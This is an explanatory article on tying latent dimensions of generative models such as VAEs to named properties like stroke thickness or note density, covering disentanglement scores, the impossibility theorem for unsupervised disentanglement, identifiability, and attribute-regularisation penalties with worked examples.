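# Tying the latent dimensions of generative models to named properties

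## What is a latent dimension, and what does it mean to tie one to a named property?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as images, melodies, molecules or sentences, and then produces new ones. Many of these models build each output from a short list of numbers, the latent vector *z*. A neural network *g* turns the vector into an output, *x* = *g*(*z*), and a different vector gives a different output. Each number in the vector is one latent dimension. A model of handwritten digits might use sixteen of them to produce an image of 784 pixels. The dimensions are called latent, or hidden, because the training data contain examples but no values of *z*. During training, each dimension comes to be used in a way that helps reproduce the data, and this use usually doesn't match any property that people have a word for.

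Tying a latent dimension to a named property means training the model so that the dimension's value rises and falls with something people can name and measure, such as the thickness of a digit's pen strokes or the number of notes in a melody. Pati and Lerch (2019) complain in *Latent Space Regularization for Explicit Control of Musical Attributes* that music generators often give users no meaningful control over the result. A tied dimension could provide that control, for example as a slider for rhythmic complexity.

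*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a generative model as simulating how the data came about, from hidden causes to pixels. A classifier works in the opposite direction, from pixels to a label. If the hidden causes in a generative model matched causes that people recognise, the model would not need a separate explanation, but ordinary training does not guarantee that they will match.

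### The variational autoencoder

Much of the work on tied dimensions uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). They assume that for every example *x*, a latent vector *z* was first drawn from a simple distribution, called the prior, and *x* was then drawn from a distribution that depends on *z*. The prior is usually a standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in every dimension.

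The trouble is that nobody knows which *z* belongs to which image. To work out how probable the model makes an image, one would have to add up the contributions of every *z* that might have produced it, and with a neural network in the middle that sum is out of reach. So a VAE has a second network, the encoder, which estimates what *z* could have been. For one training image, say a 7, the procedure runs like this:

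1. The encoder takes in the image and outputs two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It therefore gives a range of plausible values and not a single point.
2. The program draws a value from that range by computing *z* = μ + σε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal. Written this way, the randomness sits outside the network, and training can still work out how a small change in μ or σ would have affected the result.
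3. The decoder, which is the function *g*, turns *z* into an image.
4. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, compares this image with the original and adds a charge for the latent values that the encoder used.

The comparison in the last step is the reconstruction loss, for instance the squared difference between the two images, pixel by pixel. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the encoder's range from the prior. For normal distributions it has a simple form, and each latent dimension contributes

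½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, because its range matches the prior and carries no information about the image. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2 units, and keeping the mean at 0 but narrowing the range to σ = 0.1 adds about 1.8. A VAE therefore encodes information about the image only where this improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term. Many variants multiply the KL term by a weight, β, to raise or lower this penalty.

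The KL term also makes generation possible. Once training is over, a user can discard the encoder, draw *z* from the prior and decode it. This works only if values from the prior resemble the values that the decoder met during training, and the KL term pushes them together. (Papers often write the same objective with the sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, since it can never exceed the log-probability that the model assigns to the data.)

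Two other families of generative model appear in this literature. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed one of them, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks together. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability that an example came from the real data, and the generator learns to turn random noise *z* into outputs that the discriminator rates as real. The noise vector serves as the latent vector, but the basic design has no encoder, so finding the *z* behind an existing image takes another network.

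A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) add noise to training images over 1,000 steps by a fixed rule and train a network to reverse the process. Each noisy intermediate image is a latent variable with as many numbers as the image itself, so there is no short vector whose entries one could name. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) instead run the diffusion in the compressed space of an autoencoder, and one of their two versions of that autoencoder has a slight KL penalty towards a standard normal, as in a VAE. VAE-style latents therefore remain in newer image generators, although there they form a grid laid out like the picture.

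### Entangled and disentangled dimensions

A toy model of the digit 7 might have two latent dimensions. The first sets the stroke thickness, which is 3 + *z*₁ pixels, and the second sets the slant, which is 10 × *z*₂ degrees. To see what *z*₁ does, one can hold *z*₂ at 0, set *z*₁ to −1, 0 and 1, and decode each vector. This produces a row of three upright sevens with strokes of 2, 3 and 4 pixels. Such a row, in which one dimension varies and the others stay constant, is called a latent traversal and is common in this field's papers. These two dimensions are disentangled because each controls one factor of the data that the other does not affect.

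Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a model whose dimensions are *u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. A traversal of *u*₁ from −1.4 to 1.4 gives a thin seven leaning one way, then a medium upright one, then a thick one leaning the other way. These dimensions are entangled, since a user who wanted to thicken the stroke without changing the slant would have to raise both by 0.7. Yet the rotated model can produce exactly the same sevens and has lost no information. The prior doesn't distinguish the two models either, because a standard normal in two dimensions is unchanged by rotation.

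Researchers do not fully agree on how strict the ideal should be. In a common version, recorded in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), a change in one latent dimension affects only one factor and vice versa. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, separate three criteria. A code is modular if each dimension carries information about at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies only one or a few dimensions, and explicit if a simple rule recovers the factor from the code. They would drop compactness from the definition. Their example is the orientation of an object. A single number for the angle puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale, while a pair of numbers, the sine and cosine, keeps them close. The objection is fair, and it applies to tied dimensions, which are compact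 by design. Properties that run from less to more, such as thickness, suit a single dimension much better than circular ones.

### Properties, and what tying requires

A property is a function *a*(*x*) that takes an output and returns a value. The kind of function determines what anyone can check afterwards.

Some properties are computed with a formula. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) supplies such measurements for handwritten digits, including thickness and slant. According to *LeapFactual* (2025), a program converts the image to black and white, finds the digit's skeleton, and measures thickness as the average distance from the skeleton to the nearest border. Slant is a horizontal shearing angle. For single bars of melody, Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, count the notes (note density) and subtract the lowest pitch from the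 highest (pitch range). A formula gives the same answer every time and works on generated outputs as well as training data, but it may not measure what people mean by the word. A formula for "rhythmic complexity", for example, needs some argument that its values correlate with what listeners hear. Pati and Lerch chose their measure in 2019 partly because earlier work had found such a correlation.

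Other properties depend on human judgment. No formula determines whether a face is smiling, so annotators label photographs, and the property is then usually called a concept. These labels cover only the photographs that were annotated, so to judge newly generated faces, researchers either ask people again or train a classifier on the existing labels. If they use a classifier, its mistakes affect the measurement.

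In Pati and Lerch's formulation, an output that has more of the property than another should also have a higher value in the tied dimension, so if *a*(*x*ᵢ) > *a*(*x*ⱼ), then *z*ᵢ > *z*ⱼ. This fixes only the order, so a step from 0 to 1 in that dimension may add one note and a step from 1 to 2 may add five. One way to impose the requirement is attribute regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss. A concept bottleneck builds the names into the network itself, as a layer of named units through which the computation must pass.

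### Scores for a latent space

Four scores recur in this literature, and they reward different things.

The interpretability score measures how well one dimension alone predicts a property. *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* (Adel, Ghahramani and Weller, 2018) computes it in two steps. It picks the dimension most informative about the property, then tests how well a simple linear relationship predicts the property from that dimension. Pati and Lerch replaced the linear classifier in the second step with linear regression, and later music papers report that version. A score near 1 means that a straight line predicts the property almost exactly. No person takes part in the test, so the score does not measure whether people can interpret the dimension.

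Mutual information, on which the next two scores rest, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looks at each property in turn, finds the two dimensions with the most information about it, and subtracts the runner-up from the leader. Dividing by the total uncertainty in the property puts the gap between 0 and 1, and the score is the average over properties. Suppose thickness has four equally common levels, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. If the leading dimension carries 1.6 bits about it and the next carries 0.2, the gap is (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7. In the rotated model above, both dimensions know equally much about thickness and the gap is 0. It is also 0 if two dimensions each carry the full 1.6 bits, so a tied dimension can predict its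 property superbly while the MIG stays low, simply because some other dimension holds a copy. (Separated attribute predictability, or SAP, makes the same kind of subtraction with prediction errors.)

Modularity is computed for each dimension and measures how close it comes to carrying information about only one property. In Ridgeway and Mozer's formula, a dimension with 1.6 bits of information about thickness and 0.4 about slant, where these are the only two properties, scores 1 − (0.4/1.6)² ≈ 0.94. A dimension with 0.016 and 0.004 bits also scores 0.94. The score depends only on the proportions, so a nearly useless dimension can score high, and high modularity by itself is weak evidence. Ridgeway and Mozer themselves warn that the average modularity does not show whether the code represents each factor well.

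Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the examples, one by latent value and one by property, and equals 1 if they agree perfectly. Papers report the best value that any dimension reaches. Spearman correlation is the closest match to the ordering requirement on a tied dimension, and it does not depend on whether the relationship is a straight line or a curve.

These measures are still in use. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on robot actions, reports both MIG and modularity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) estimates that MIG needs roughly 500 or more examples to be reliable, while correlation measures need fewer. It also warns that disentanglement scores can reflect predictability rather than disentanglement when the factors depend on one another. For example, thick strokes cover more area, so a dimension that carries thickness will also carry some information about area, however well the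 model has learned.

### Encoding, control and understanding

All four scores are usually computed by running existing examples through the encoder and comparing the latent values with the property. They test whether the dimension *encodes* the property.

*Control* is a claim about the decoder. To test it, one sets the dimension by hand (an intervention), generates an output, and measures the property in that output, along with everything that should have stayed the same. A dimension can encode a property well without controlling it. Suppose dimensions 1 and 5 both encode thickness, but the decoder uses only dimension 5. Dimension 1 may have an interpretability score close to 1, yet changing it does nothing to the strokes. In another case, changing a dimension may thicken the strokes but also turn a 7 into a 1 partway through the traversal. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*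 (2024) proposes scoring disentanglement on the generated images, because changing one property of an object in a disentangled representation should leave its other properties alone, and this is visible in the pixels whatever form the latent code takes. Conversely, a GAN may have a dimension that reliably thickens strokes but no encoder to score.

Testing whether people understand a model requires studying people. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, describe two ways researchers have measured understanding. One is the accuracy of a user's mental model, which an interviewer can estimate by counting the true and false things the user says about the system. The other, more common, is simulability, meaning whether the user can predict what the model will do in a new case. Someone who has mastered a working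 thickness slider could still fail both tests, because they may not know what the other fifteen dimensions do or how they combine with it. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had compared disentanglement measures with what people find understandable.

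## Can a model find interpretable dimensions without being told the properties?

Labels cost money, and they cover only the properties somebody thought of in advance. From about 2016, several groups therefore tried to learn disentangled dimensions from unlabelled data. They assumed that images vary in a few independent ways (a face turns, the light moves, the expression changes) and hoped to find a training loss that would be lowest when each had its own dimension.

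### Three changes to the loss

β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced, makes the smallest change. Its loss is

reconstruction loss + β × KL term,

with β above 1, so that every bit of information the encoder keeps about an image costs more. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that a tight limit on information, combined with a prior whose dimensions are independent, would favour a code that gives independent factors separate dimensions.

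They tested this on 737,280 synthetic images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. Their test takes pairs of images that share one factor, say size, and averages how far apart the encoder places the two images in each dimension. A linear classifier then predicts which factor the pairs share. It was right 99.2% of the time for β-VAE with β = 4, against 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. But the test is lenient. Chen and colleagues pointed out, when they proposed the mutual information gap, that it does not check whether a factor lies along a single axis. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, scored 84.9% even though its axes generally don't line up with the factors.

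The heavier KL term also makes reconstructions blurrier, and factors that alter only a few pixels can disappear from the code. There is no formula for the best β, so Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing it with some labels or by looking at traversals.

β-TCVAE, from the same paper as the mutual information gap, is more selective. Averaged over the training set, the KL term is a sum of three parts, and β-TCVAE puts the weight on only one of them:

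reconstruction loss + *I*(*x*; *z*) + β × TC(*z*) + Σ KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ)).

*I*(*x*; *z*) is the information that the latent vector carries about the example. The last part measures how far each dimension's overall distribution *q*(*z*ⱼ) is from its prior *p*(*z*ⱼ). The total correlation, TC, measures statistical dependence between the dimensions. It is 0 if they are independent and about 0.5 for two normal dimensions with a correlation of 0.8. This version gave a better trade-off between disentanglement and fit to the data, although Chen and colleagues noted that half of the runs could still do poorly. Whether penalizing *I*(*x*; *z*) helps or hurts remains controversial, according to *Disentangling Granularity* (2025).

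*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) split the input of a GAN's generator into ordinary noise *z* and a short code *c*. A GAN has no KL term to reweight, so the paper instead subtracted λ × *I*(*c*; *g*(*z*, *c*)), the weighted mutual information between the code and the image, from the generator's loss. This rewards the generator for making images from which the code can be inferred. The mutual information can't be computed directly, so another network predicts *c* from the image, and how well it predicts gives a lower bound. For handwritten digits, the code consisted of one ten-way category and two continuous numbers. After training, changing the category mostly changed the digit, while changing the two numbers changed its rotation and width.

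The training used no labels, but the results still depended on some human knowledge. Whoever chose a ten-way category for the digits already knew that there are ten. For faces and chairs, the published pictures for each factor come from whichever of five runs looked most like earlier supervised results.

### The impossibility theorem

Independence between dimensions is what β-TCVAE asks for directly and β-VAE indirectly. It isn't enough, as the toy model of the digit 7 shows. Its thickness dimension *z*₁ and slant dimension *z*₂ are independent standard normals, and so are the rotated dimensions *u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. Each of these has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var *z*₁ − Var *z*₂) = ½(1 − 1) = 0, and for variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. A second decoder can compensate for the rotation by undoing it:

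thickness = 3 + (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and slant = 10 × (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/√2.

The vector *z* = (1, 0.5) gives a stroke 4 pixels thick and a slant of 5 degrees. The rotated vector is about (1.06, 0.35), and the second decoder turns it into the same seven. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies. But in the second model, raising *u*₁ by 1 adds both 0.7 pixels of thickness and 7 degrees of slant.

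Suppose a learning method, given only the images, returns thickness and slant. These dimensions are disentangled if the first model produced the images and entangled if the second did, but we cannot tell from the images which model it was. The total correlation is 0 in both models. People prefer the first because they already have words for thickness and slant.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives a general proof that also covers priors other than the normal. Any latent vector with two or more independent dimensions can be transformed in infinitely many ways that keep its distribution the same but make every new dimension depend on every old one. The proof converts each variable to a standard normal, rotates the resulting vector, and converts back. For example, if two variables are spread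 evenly between 0 and 1, the pair (0.84, 0.5) becomes roughly (1, 0), then (0.7, 0.7) after rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.76).

Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. These preferences also have to suit the data. The proof assumes independent dimensions, but Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, show that the same problem affects any prior that does not depend on an additional observation.

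### Twelve thousand models

Existing methods might still happen to have the right built-in biases. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They applied six methods, including β-VAE and β-TCVAE, to seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. They trained each method on each dataset at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting. (The seed determines random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.) All the models had ten latent dimensions and the same network design.

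The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, runs with a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a good one.

This matters more because reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation did not reliably identify the lucky runs. Settings that had scored best on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was also different.

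Most of the penalties control the sampled latent values, but researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation. The study also found that as the penalty increased, the total correlation of the sampled values generally fell, as intended, but the total correlation of the means rose for most methods.

The experiment used simple images and one network design, so it does not rule out a better unsupervised method. For someone who wants to use such a model, though, the result is arguably more discouraging than the theorem, because a good model may well be among the fifty but the user has no way to tell which one it is.

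### A few labels

A few labels might be enough if the difficulty lies in choosing the right model. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four of the data sets, assuming that labels were available for 100 or 1,000 images. The theorem does not apply here, because labels are direct observations of the factors.

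They first used the labels only to choose among finished models. The mutual information gap, computed on 100 labelled images, ranked models in much the same order as most of the scores computed on 10,000 test images. *Who Guards the Guardians?* recommends more than 100 images for a reliable value, but a less precise value is enough to pick a good model.

The alternative was to use the labels during training, with an extra loss term that pulls each latent dimension towards its own factor. This is attribute regularisation on a small scale. With 100 labelled images, in 70.5% of comparisons it beat using the labels only to choose a model after training. Coarse or noisy labels reduced this figure slightly, to 64.8% with at most five levels per factor and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors had a larger effect, removing the advantage at 100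 images (50.0%), though it returned at 1,000 (62.6%).

So the labels need not be many or exact. But somebody has to know which factors to label.

### Preferences that the theorem leaves out

The rotation argument compares models by the probability they give to the images, but a VAE's loss exceeds the negative log of that probability by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over *z* and the true distribution of *z* given the image. The encoder outputs only one σ per dimension. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) argues that this restriction, which researchers probably adopted for convenience, breaks the symmetry between rotated models.

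Suppose an image of a 7 determines *z*₁ to within a standard deviation of 0.1, but *z*₂ only to within 0.5, because thickness affects more pixels. The plausible values form an ellipse aligned with the axes, which the encoder can describe exactly with σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.5. In the rotated model, the same ellipse lies at 45 degrees, and no pair of separate σs can express the tilt. The best compromise, about 0.14 for both, adds nearly 1 to the loss for that image, so training favours the unrotated model. If the two standard deviations were equal, the ellipse would be a circle and training would favour neither model.

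*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) shows that the best solution for a linear decoder can be unique, except for the order and sign of the dimensions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the group behind the theorem, also accepts that the structure of real data may favour some solutions over others.

This answers the theorem well but the experiment less well, because all 12,000 models had encoders of this restricted kind and the random seed still made an enormous difference. The preferred axes also need not match properties that people have words for. In the linear case, they are the directions in which the data vary most.

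### Guarantees from side information

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Khemakhem and colleagues achieve this by giving the model a second observation, *s*, with each example, such as the time of recording or a class label. In their identifiable VAE (iVAE), the prior of each latent dimension depends on *s*, and the dimensions are independent of one another given *s*. This side information need not be the property being sought.

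To see why it helps, suppose the sevens come from two writers. For writer A, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are standard normal as before. Writer B varies the thickness more and the slant less, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. For B's digits, the covariance of the rotated variables is ½(4 − 0.25) = 1.875, which makes their correlation 0.88. The variables must be independent within each writer's digits, so the data are now evidence against the rotated model. If the writers differed only in their averages, the covariance would still be 0 and the rotation would go undetected. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception holds for normal priors.

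Curved decoders require more values of *s*. If both means and variances change with *s*, the theorem requires at least 2*n* + 1 sufficiently different values for *n* latent dimensions, or 21 for ten. In a simulation designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, with five latent variables and 40 values of *s*, the iVAE's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true values, while a VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover them.

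The iVAE's identifiability guarantee is not assured on real data. *I Don't Need u* (2021), which seeks identifiability without side information, lists its conditions, which include infinite data and training that finds the best possible solution. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim about discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

More recent work applies the question to concepts in general. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) derives guarantees from differences between classes of examples, without assuming a particular form for the distributions. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires (2026) gives a general theorem that reduces proofs of such guarantees to finding where two sets overlap.

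Much of the current interest is in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a trained model's internal activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data may learn different dictionaries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists four conditions for identifiability: accurate reconstruction, dense sampling of the data, concepts that remain distinct when they occur together, and enough variety in which concepts occur together. The last condition resembles the variety that the iVAE requires in *s*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires seeing one change while the other stays fixed. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports more encouraging results in practice. In its tests on known concepts, sparse autoencoders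 trained on large natural data sets did about as well as the best ones trained on purpose-built data.

### What remains to be done by hand

Even when a model learns one clean dimension per factor, its user sees only numbered dimensions without names. Dimension 4 may represent thickness, with higher values meaning thinner strokes. The identifiability theorems allow the order and direction of the dimensions to be arbitrary. The usual score for such models hides this because it is computed after each dimension is matched to the true factor with which it correlates best. Outside a simulation, there are no true factors to match against.

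The early experiments needed the same work. Chen, Duan and colleagues obtained a digit classifier with a 5% error rate from InfoGAN's ten-way category, but only after matching each category to a digit. They also rearranged the categories for the published figure, because the categories had no order. β-VAE encoded the rotation of the synthetic shapes in two dimensions that resembled a sine and a cosine, and a person looking at only one of them might not recognise it as rotation. On celebrity photographs, Chen and colleagues found one β-TCVAE dimension that represented both moustaches and glasses, and another that represented both smiles and shadows.

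To find out which property each dimension encodes, someone has to decode a traversal of every dimension and inspect the outputs, or encode labelled examples and see which dimension follows which label. The second method requires the labels that unsupervised training was meant to avoid. Either way, the work has to be repeated after every training run, because a new seed can reorder the dimensions and flip their signs.

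## How does a training penalty attach a property to one dimension?

A developer who knows in advance which properties matter can assign each one a dimension before training, instead of searching for names for the dimensions afterwards. For example, dimension 1 might be assigned to the number of notes. The developer then adds a term to the loss that is large whenever the dimension and the property disagree, so the dimension has the same meaning and the same direction after every run. This method is called attribute regularisation, and its main versions compare either how fast the property rises along the dimension, how the two order the examples, or their actual values. That choice determines which properties a method can handle and how much a user knows about the finished slider.

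### Fixing the slope

Hadjeres, Nielsen and Pachet (2017), in *GLSR-VAE*, put their penalty on the decoder. Given a latent vector *z*, their decoder outputs probabilities for the notes of a melody, and from these one can work out the average number of notes it would produce, *G*(*z*). The penalty looks at the slope ∂*G*/∂*z*₁, which is how fast this average rises as the tied dimension *z*₁ increases and the other dimensions stay constant. It adds

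−log *r*(∂*G*/∂*z*₁)

to the loss, where *r* is a normal distribution around the slope that the developer wants. Hadjeres and colleagues chose a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, so that one unit of *z*₁ should add two notes. Apart from a constant, the penalty is then 5 × (slope − 2)². A slope of 1.5 costs 1.25, and a flat slope, where changing *z*₁ does nothing, costs 20.

Training with this term requires calculating how a small change in the decoder's weights would change the slope. The property therefore has to be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the decoder's output. The number of notes in a finished melody isn't differentiable, because it jumps from one whole number to the next, but the average count is, because it depends on probabilities that change smoothly. Hadjeres and colleagues trained with the average and then checked the real count in the most probable melody.

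A test of the penalty used two-bar excerpts from the soprano parts of Bach's chorales and a model with twelve latent dimensions. Without the penalty, the note count showed no predictable pattern across a plane through the latent space. With it, the count rose along every line parallel to the tied axis, and reconstruction accuracy fell by about 1%.

With a steeper target, a mean slope of 5, the plane split into two separate regions, which Hadjeres and colleagues attributed to an increase too large for the prior's range. About 95% of a standard normal lies between −2 and 2. Over that range, a slope of 2 adds 8 notes and a slope of 5 adds 20, which is probably more than the note counts of two-bar chorale melodies vary. The right slope therefore depends on the property and the data, and Hadjeres and colleagues left open how to choose it.

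The need for smoothness is the bigger limitation. For example, the program that measures stroke thickness in handwritten digits first converts the image to black and white. Each pixel jumps from one to the other, so there is no useful slope. Labels from human annotators have no formula to differentiate.

### Comparing pairs

Pati and Lerch avoided the problem by taking the property values from the training examples, where they are fixed numbers that a program or a person has already supplied. Their model, the attribute-regularised VAE (AR-VAE), requires only that the tied dimension put the examples in the same order as the property does. For each batch of training examples, the calculation has three steps:

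1. Subtract the property values for every pair of examples, *D*ₐ(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*x*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ⱼ).
2. Subtract the values of the tied dimension *r* for the same pairs, *D*ᵣ(*i*, *j*) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ.
3. Compute the penalty, *L* = MAE(tanh(δ*D*ᵣ) − sgn(*D*ₐ)).

MAE is the mean absolute error, the average size of the entries without their signs. The sign function sgn turns each property difference into 1, 0 or −1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes the latent differences into the same range, but smoothly, so that training can still calculate a gradient. The number δ controls how sharply it does this. (In the 2019 version, Pati and Lerch squared the errors and had no δ.)

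Suppose a batch has three melodies, A, B and C, with 3, 5 and 9 notes. The encoder currently gives them the values 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6 in the tied dimension. Subtracting the column's melody from the row's gives these property differences:

| *D*ₐ | A (3 notes) | B (5 notes) | C (9 notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The latent differences are:

| *D*ᵣ | A (0.2) | B (−0.1) | C (0.6) |
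|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

The signs match for every pair except A and B. A has fewer notes than B but a higher latent value, so this pair is in the wrong order.

With δ = 1, the entry for A and B is tanh(0.3) = 0.29 but should be −1, so its error is 1.29. The entry for A and C is −0.38, an error of 0.62, and the entry for B and C is −0.60, an error of 0.40. Each error appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal, and the diagonal adds nothing. The penalty is therefore 2 × (1.29 + 0.62 + 0.40)/9 ≈ 0.51.

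The gradient for each latent value is how fast the penalty would rise if that value increased slightly. It is 0.39 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.33 for C. Training moves values against the gradient, so A goes down, C goes up, and B goes up a little. The penalty pushes B up because it should be above A, and down because it should be well below C, and these two pushes nearly cancel. A single step of size 1 would change the values to −0.19, −0.04 and 0.93, putting them in the right order and reducing the penalty to 0.29.

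In a real model, the latent values can't move independently like this. Training adjusts the encoder's weights, which changes the latent values of many melodies at once, and the other terms in the loss also affect those values.

The penalty also acts only on the encoder. Unlike the slope penalty, it does not use generated output, so it does not require the decoder to use the tied dimension. The decoder uses that dimension only to the extent that a reliable note count helps it reconstruct melodies. Such a penalty should produce high encoding scores, but a separate test is needed to show whether changing the dimension changes the number of notes in the output.

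### What δ and γ do

The complete loss for a model with several tied dimensions is

reconstruction loss + β × KL term + γ × (sum of the penalties, one for each property).

The weight γ determines how much the order matters compared with the other terms in the loss, while δ determines how far apart the penalty pushes the examples. Because tanh reaches 0.95 at about 1.83, two melodies must be 1.83 apart for their error to drop to 0.05 when δ = 1, but only 0.18 apart when δ = 10. The error never quite reaches 0, so the penalty keeps pushing even correctly ordered melodies apart until the KL term, which penalizes large values, balances the push.

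A larger δ also concentrates the gradient on pairs in the wrong order. If δ is 10 in the example, the errors for the two correctly ordered pairs nearly vanish, and almost all of the gradient comes from the misordered pair, A and B. However, tanh is almost flat at 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the gradient from A and B is only about a ninth as strong as with δ = 1. A high δ could therefore slow the correction of a badly misplaced example.

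In 2019, Pati and Lerch presented their method as needing no tuning. The 2020 version has two settings, γ and δ. On handwritten digits, they found that raising δ made little difference while γ was small. Once γ was above 1, raising δ improved the interpretability score considerably but slightly worsened reconstruction. The best results came from γ between 5 and 10 and δ between 1 and 10.

Neither setting makes the spacing reflect how much the melodies differ in the property, because the penalty uses only the signs of the property differences. The penalty and its gradient would not change if melody C had 6 notes, or 30. To find out how many notes a step along the tied dimension adds, a user would have to encode a set of melodies after training and plot their note counts against their positions on that dimension. This is still much less work than searching every dimension for a meaning.

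The penalty also pulls examples with equal property values towards the same latent value. If two melodies have five notes each, the sign of the difference in note count is 0, and the error is smallest when their latent values are identical. This hardly matters for a property such as slant, where exact ties are rare. With a yes-or-no property such as smiling, the penalty would pull every example towards one of two latent values, which may be why Pati and Lerch consider it unsuitable for binary properties.

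### AR-VAE against β-VAE

In their first experiments, in 2019, Pati and Lerch tied one or two dimensions of a VAE trained on single bars of folk melody. The interpretability score was 0.84 for rhythmic complexity and 0.96 for pitch range, compared with nearly 0 in a model without the penalty. All the models reconstructed about 99% of the music correctly.

In 2020, Pati and Lerch ran a larger comparison, training AR-VAE and β-VAE with ten random seeds each on four data sets: about 700,000 synthetic images of simple shapes, 70,000 handwritten digits, bars from about 350 Bach chorales, and bars from about 20,000 folk melodies in Scottish and Irish styles. They tied latent dimensions to six properties of the digits, including thickness, slant and area. For the music, they used rhythmic complexity, pitch range, note density and contour, which describes how far the melody moves up or down.

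AR-VAE scored higher than β-VAE on all four data sets and on every measure except modularity. The gains were largest in the interpretability score and Spearman correlation, which is unsurprising because the penalty trains one dimension to follow the order of the property and these two scores measure how well it does so.

The mutual information gap improved less. Pati and Lerch inferred that other dimensions also held much information about the tied properties. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it puts a property into one dimension without removing it from the others. They attributed the modularity result to the score itself, which can be high even for dimensions that carry little information.

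AR-VAE reconstructed the shapes about as well as β-VAE and the digits better, but it did slightly worse on the folk music and more clearly worse on the chorales, the smaller of the two music collections. Pati and Lerch expected somewhat worse reconstruction because AR-VAE has to satisfy an extra constraint.

A further experiment changed the tied dimensions to make 60 variants of each of the 10,000 test digits, ten for each property. A separate classifier then identified the digit in each variant. The digit kept its identity much more often with AR-VAE than with β-VAE. With music, bars from AR-VAE did not always stay in one key. This problem was more pronounced than with β-VAE, although training a separate model for each property tended to reduce it.

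AR-VAE was trained with the property values of every example, while β-VAE was given none. The result therefore supports Locatello and colleagues' finding, from 100 labelled images, that labels help, but it can't show that comparing pairs uses the labels better than another penalty would. Pati and Lerch considered GLSR-VAE as a second baseline but rejected it because their properties were not differentiable. They also tried to adapt a supervised method designed for yes-or-no properties, without good results.

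### Matching the values

Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini (2025), in *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions*, describe a simpler penalty, which Mezza and other colleagues had used for drum patterns in 2023. It asks the tied dimension to equal the property itself, after a change of scale:

*L* = MAE(*z*ᵢ, *ã*), where *ã* = (*a* − mean)/standard deviation.

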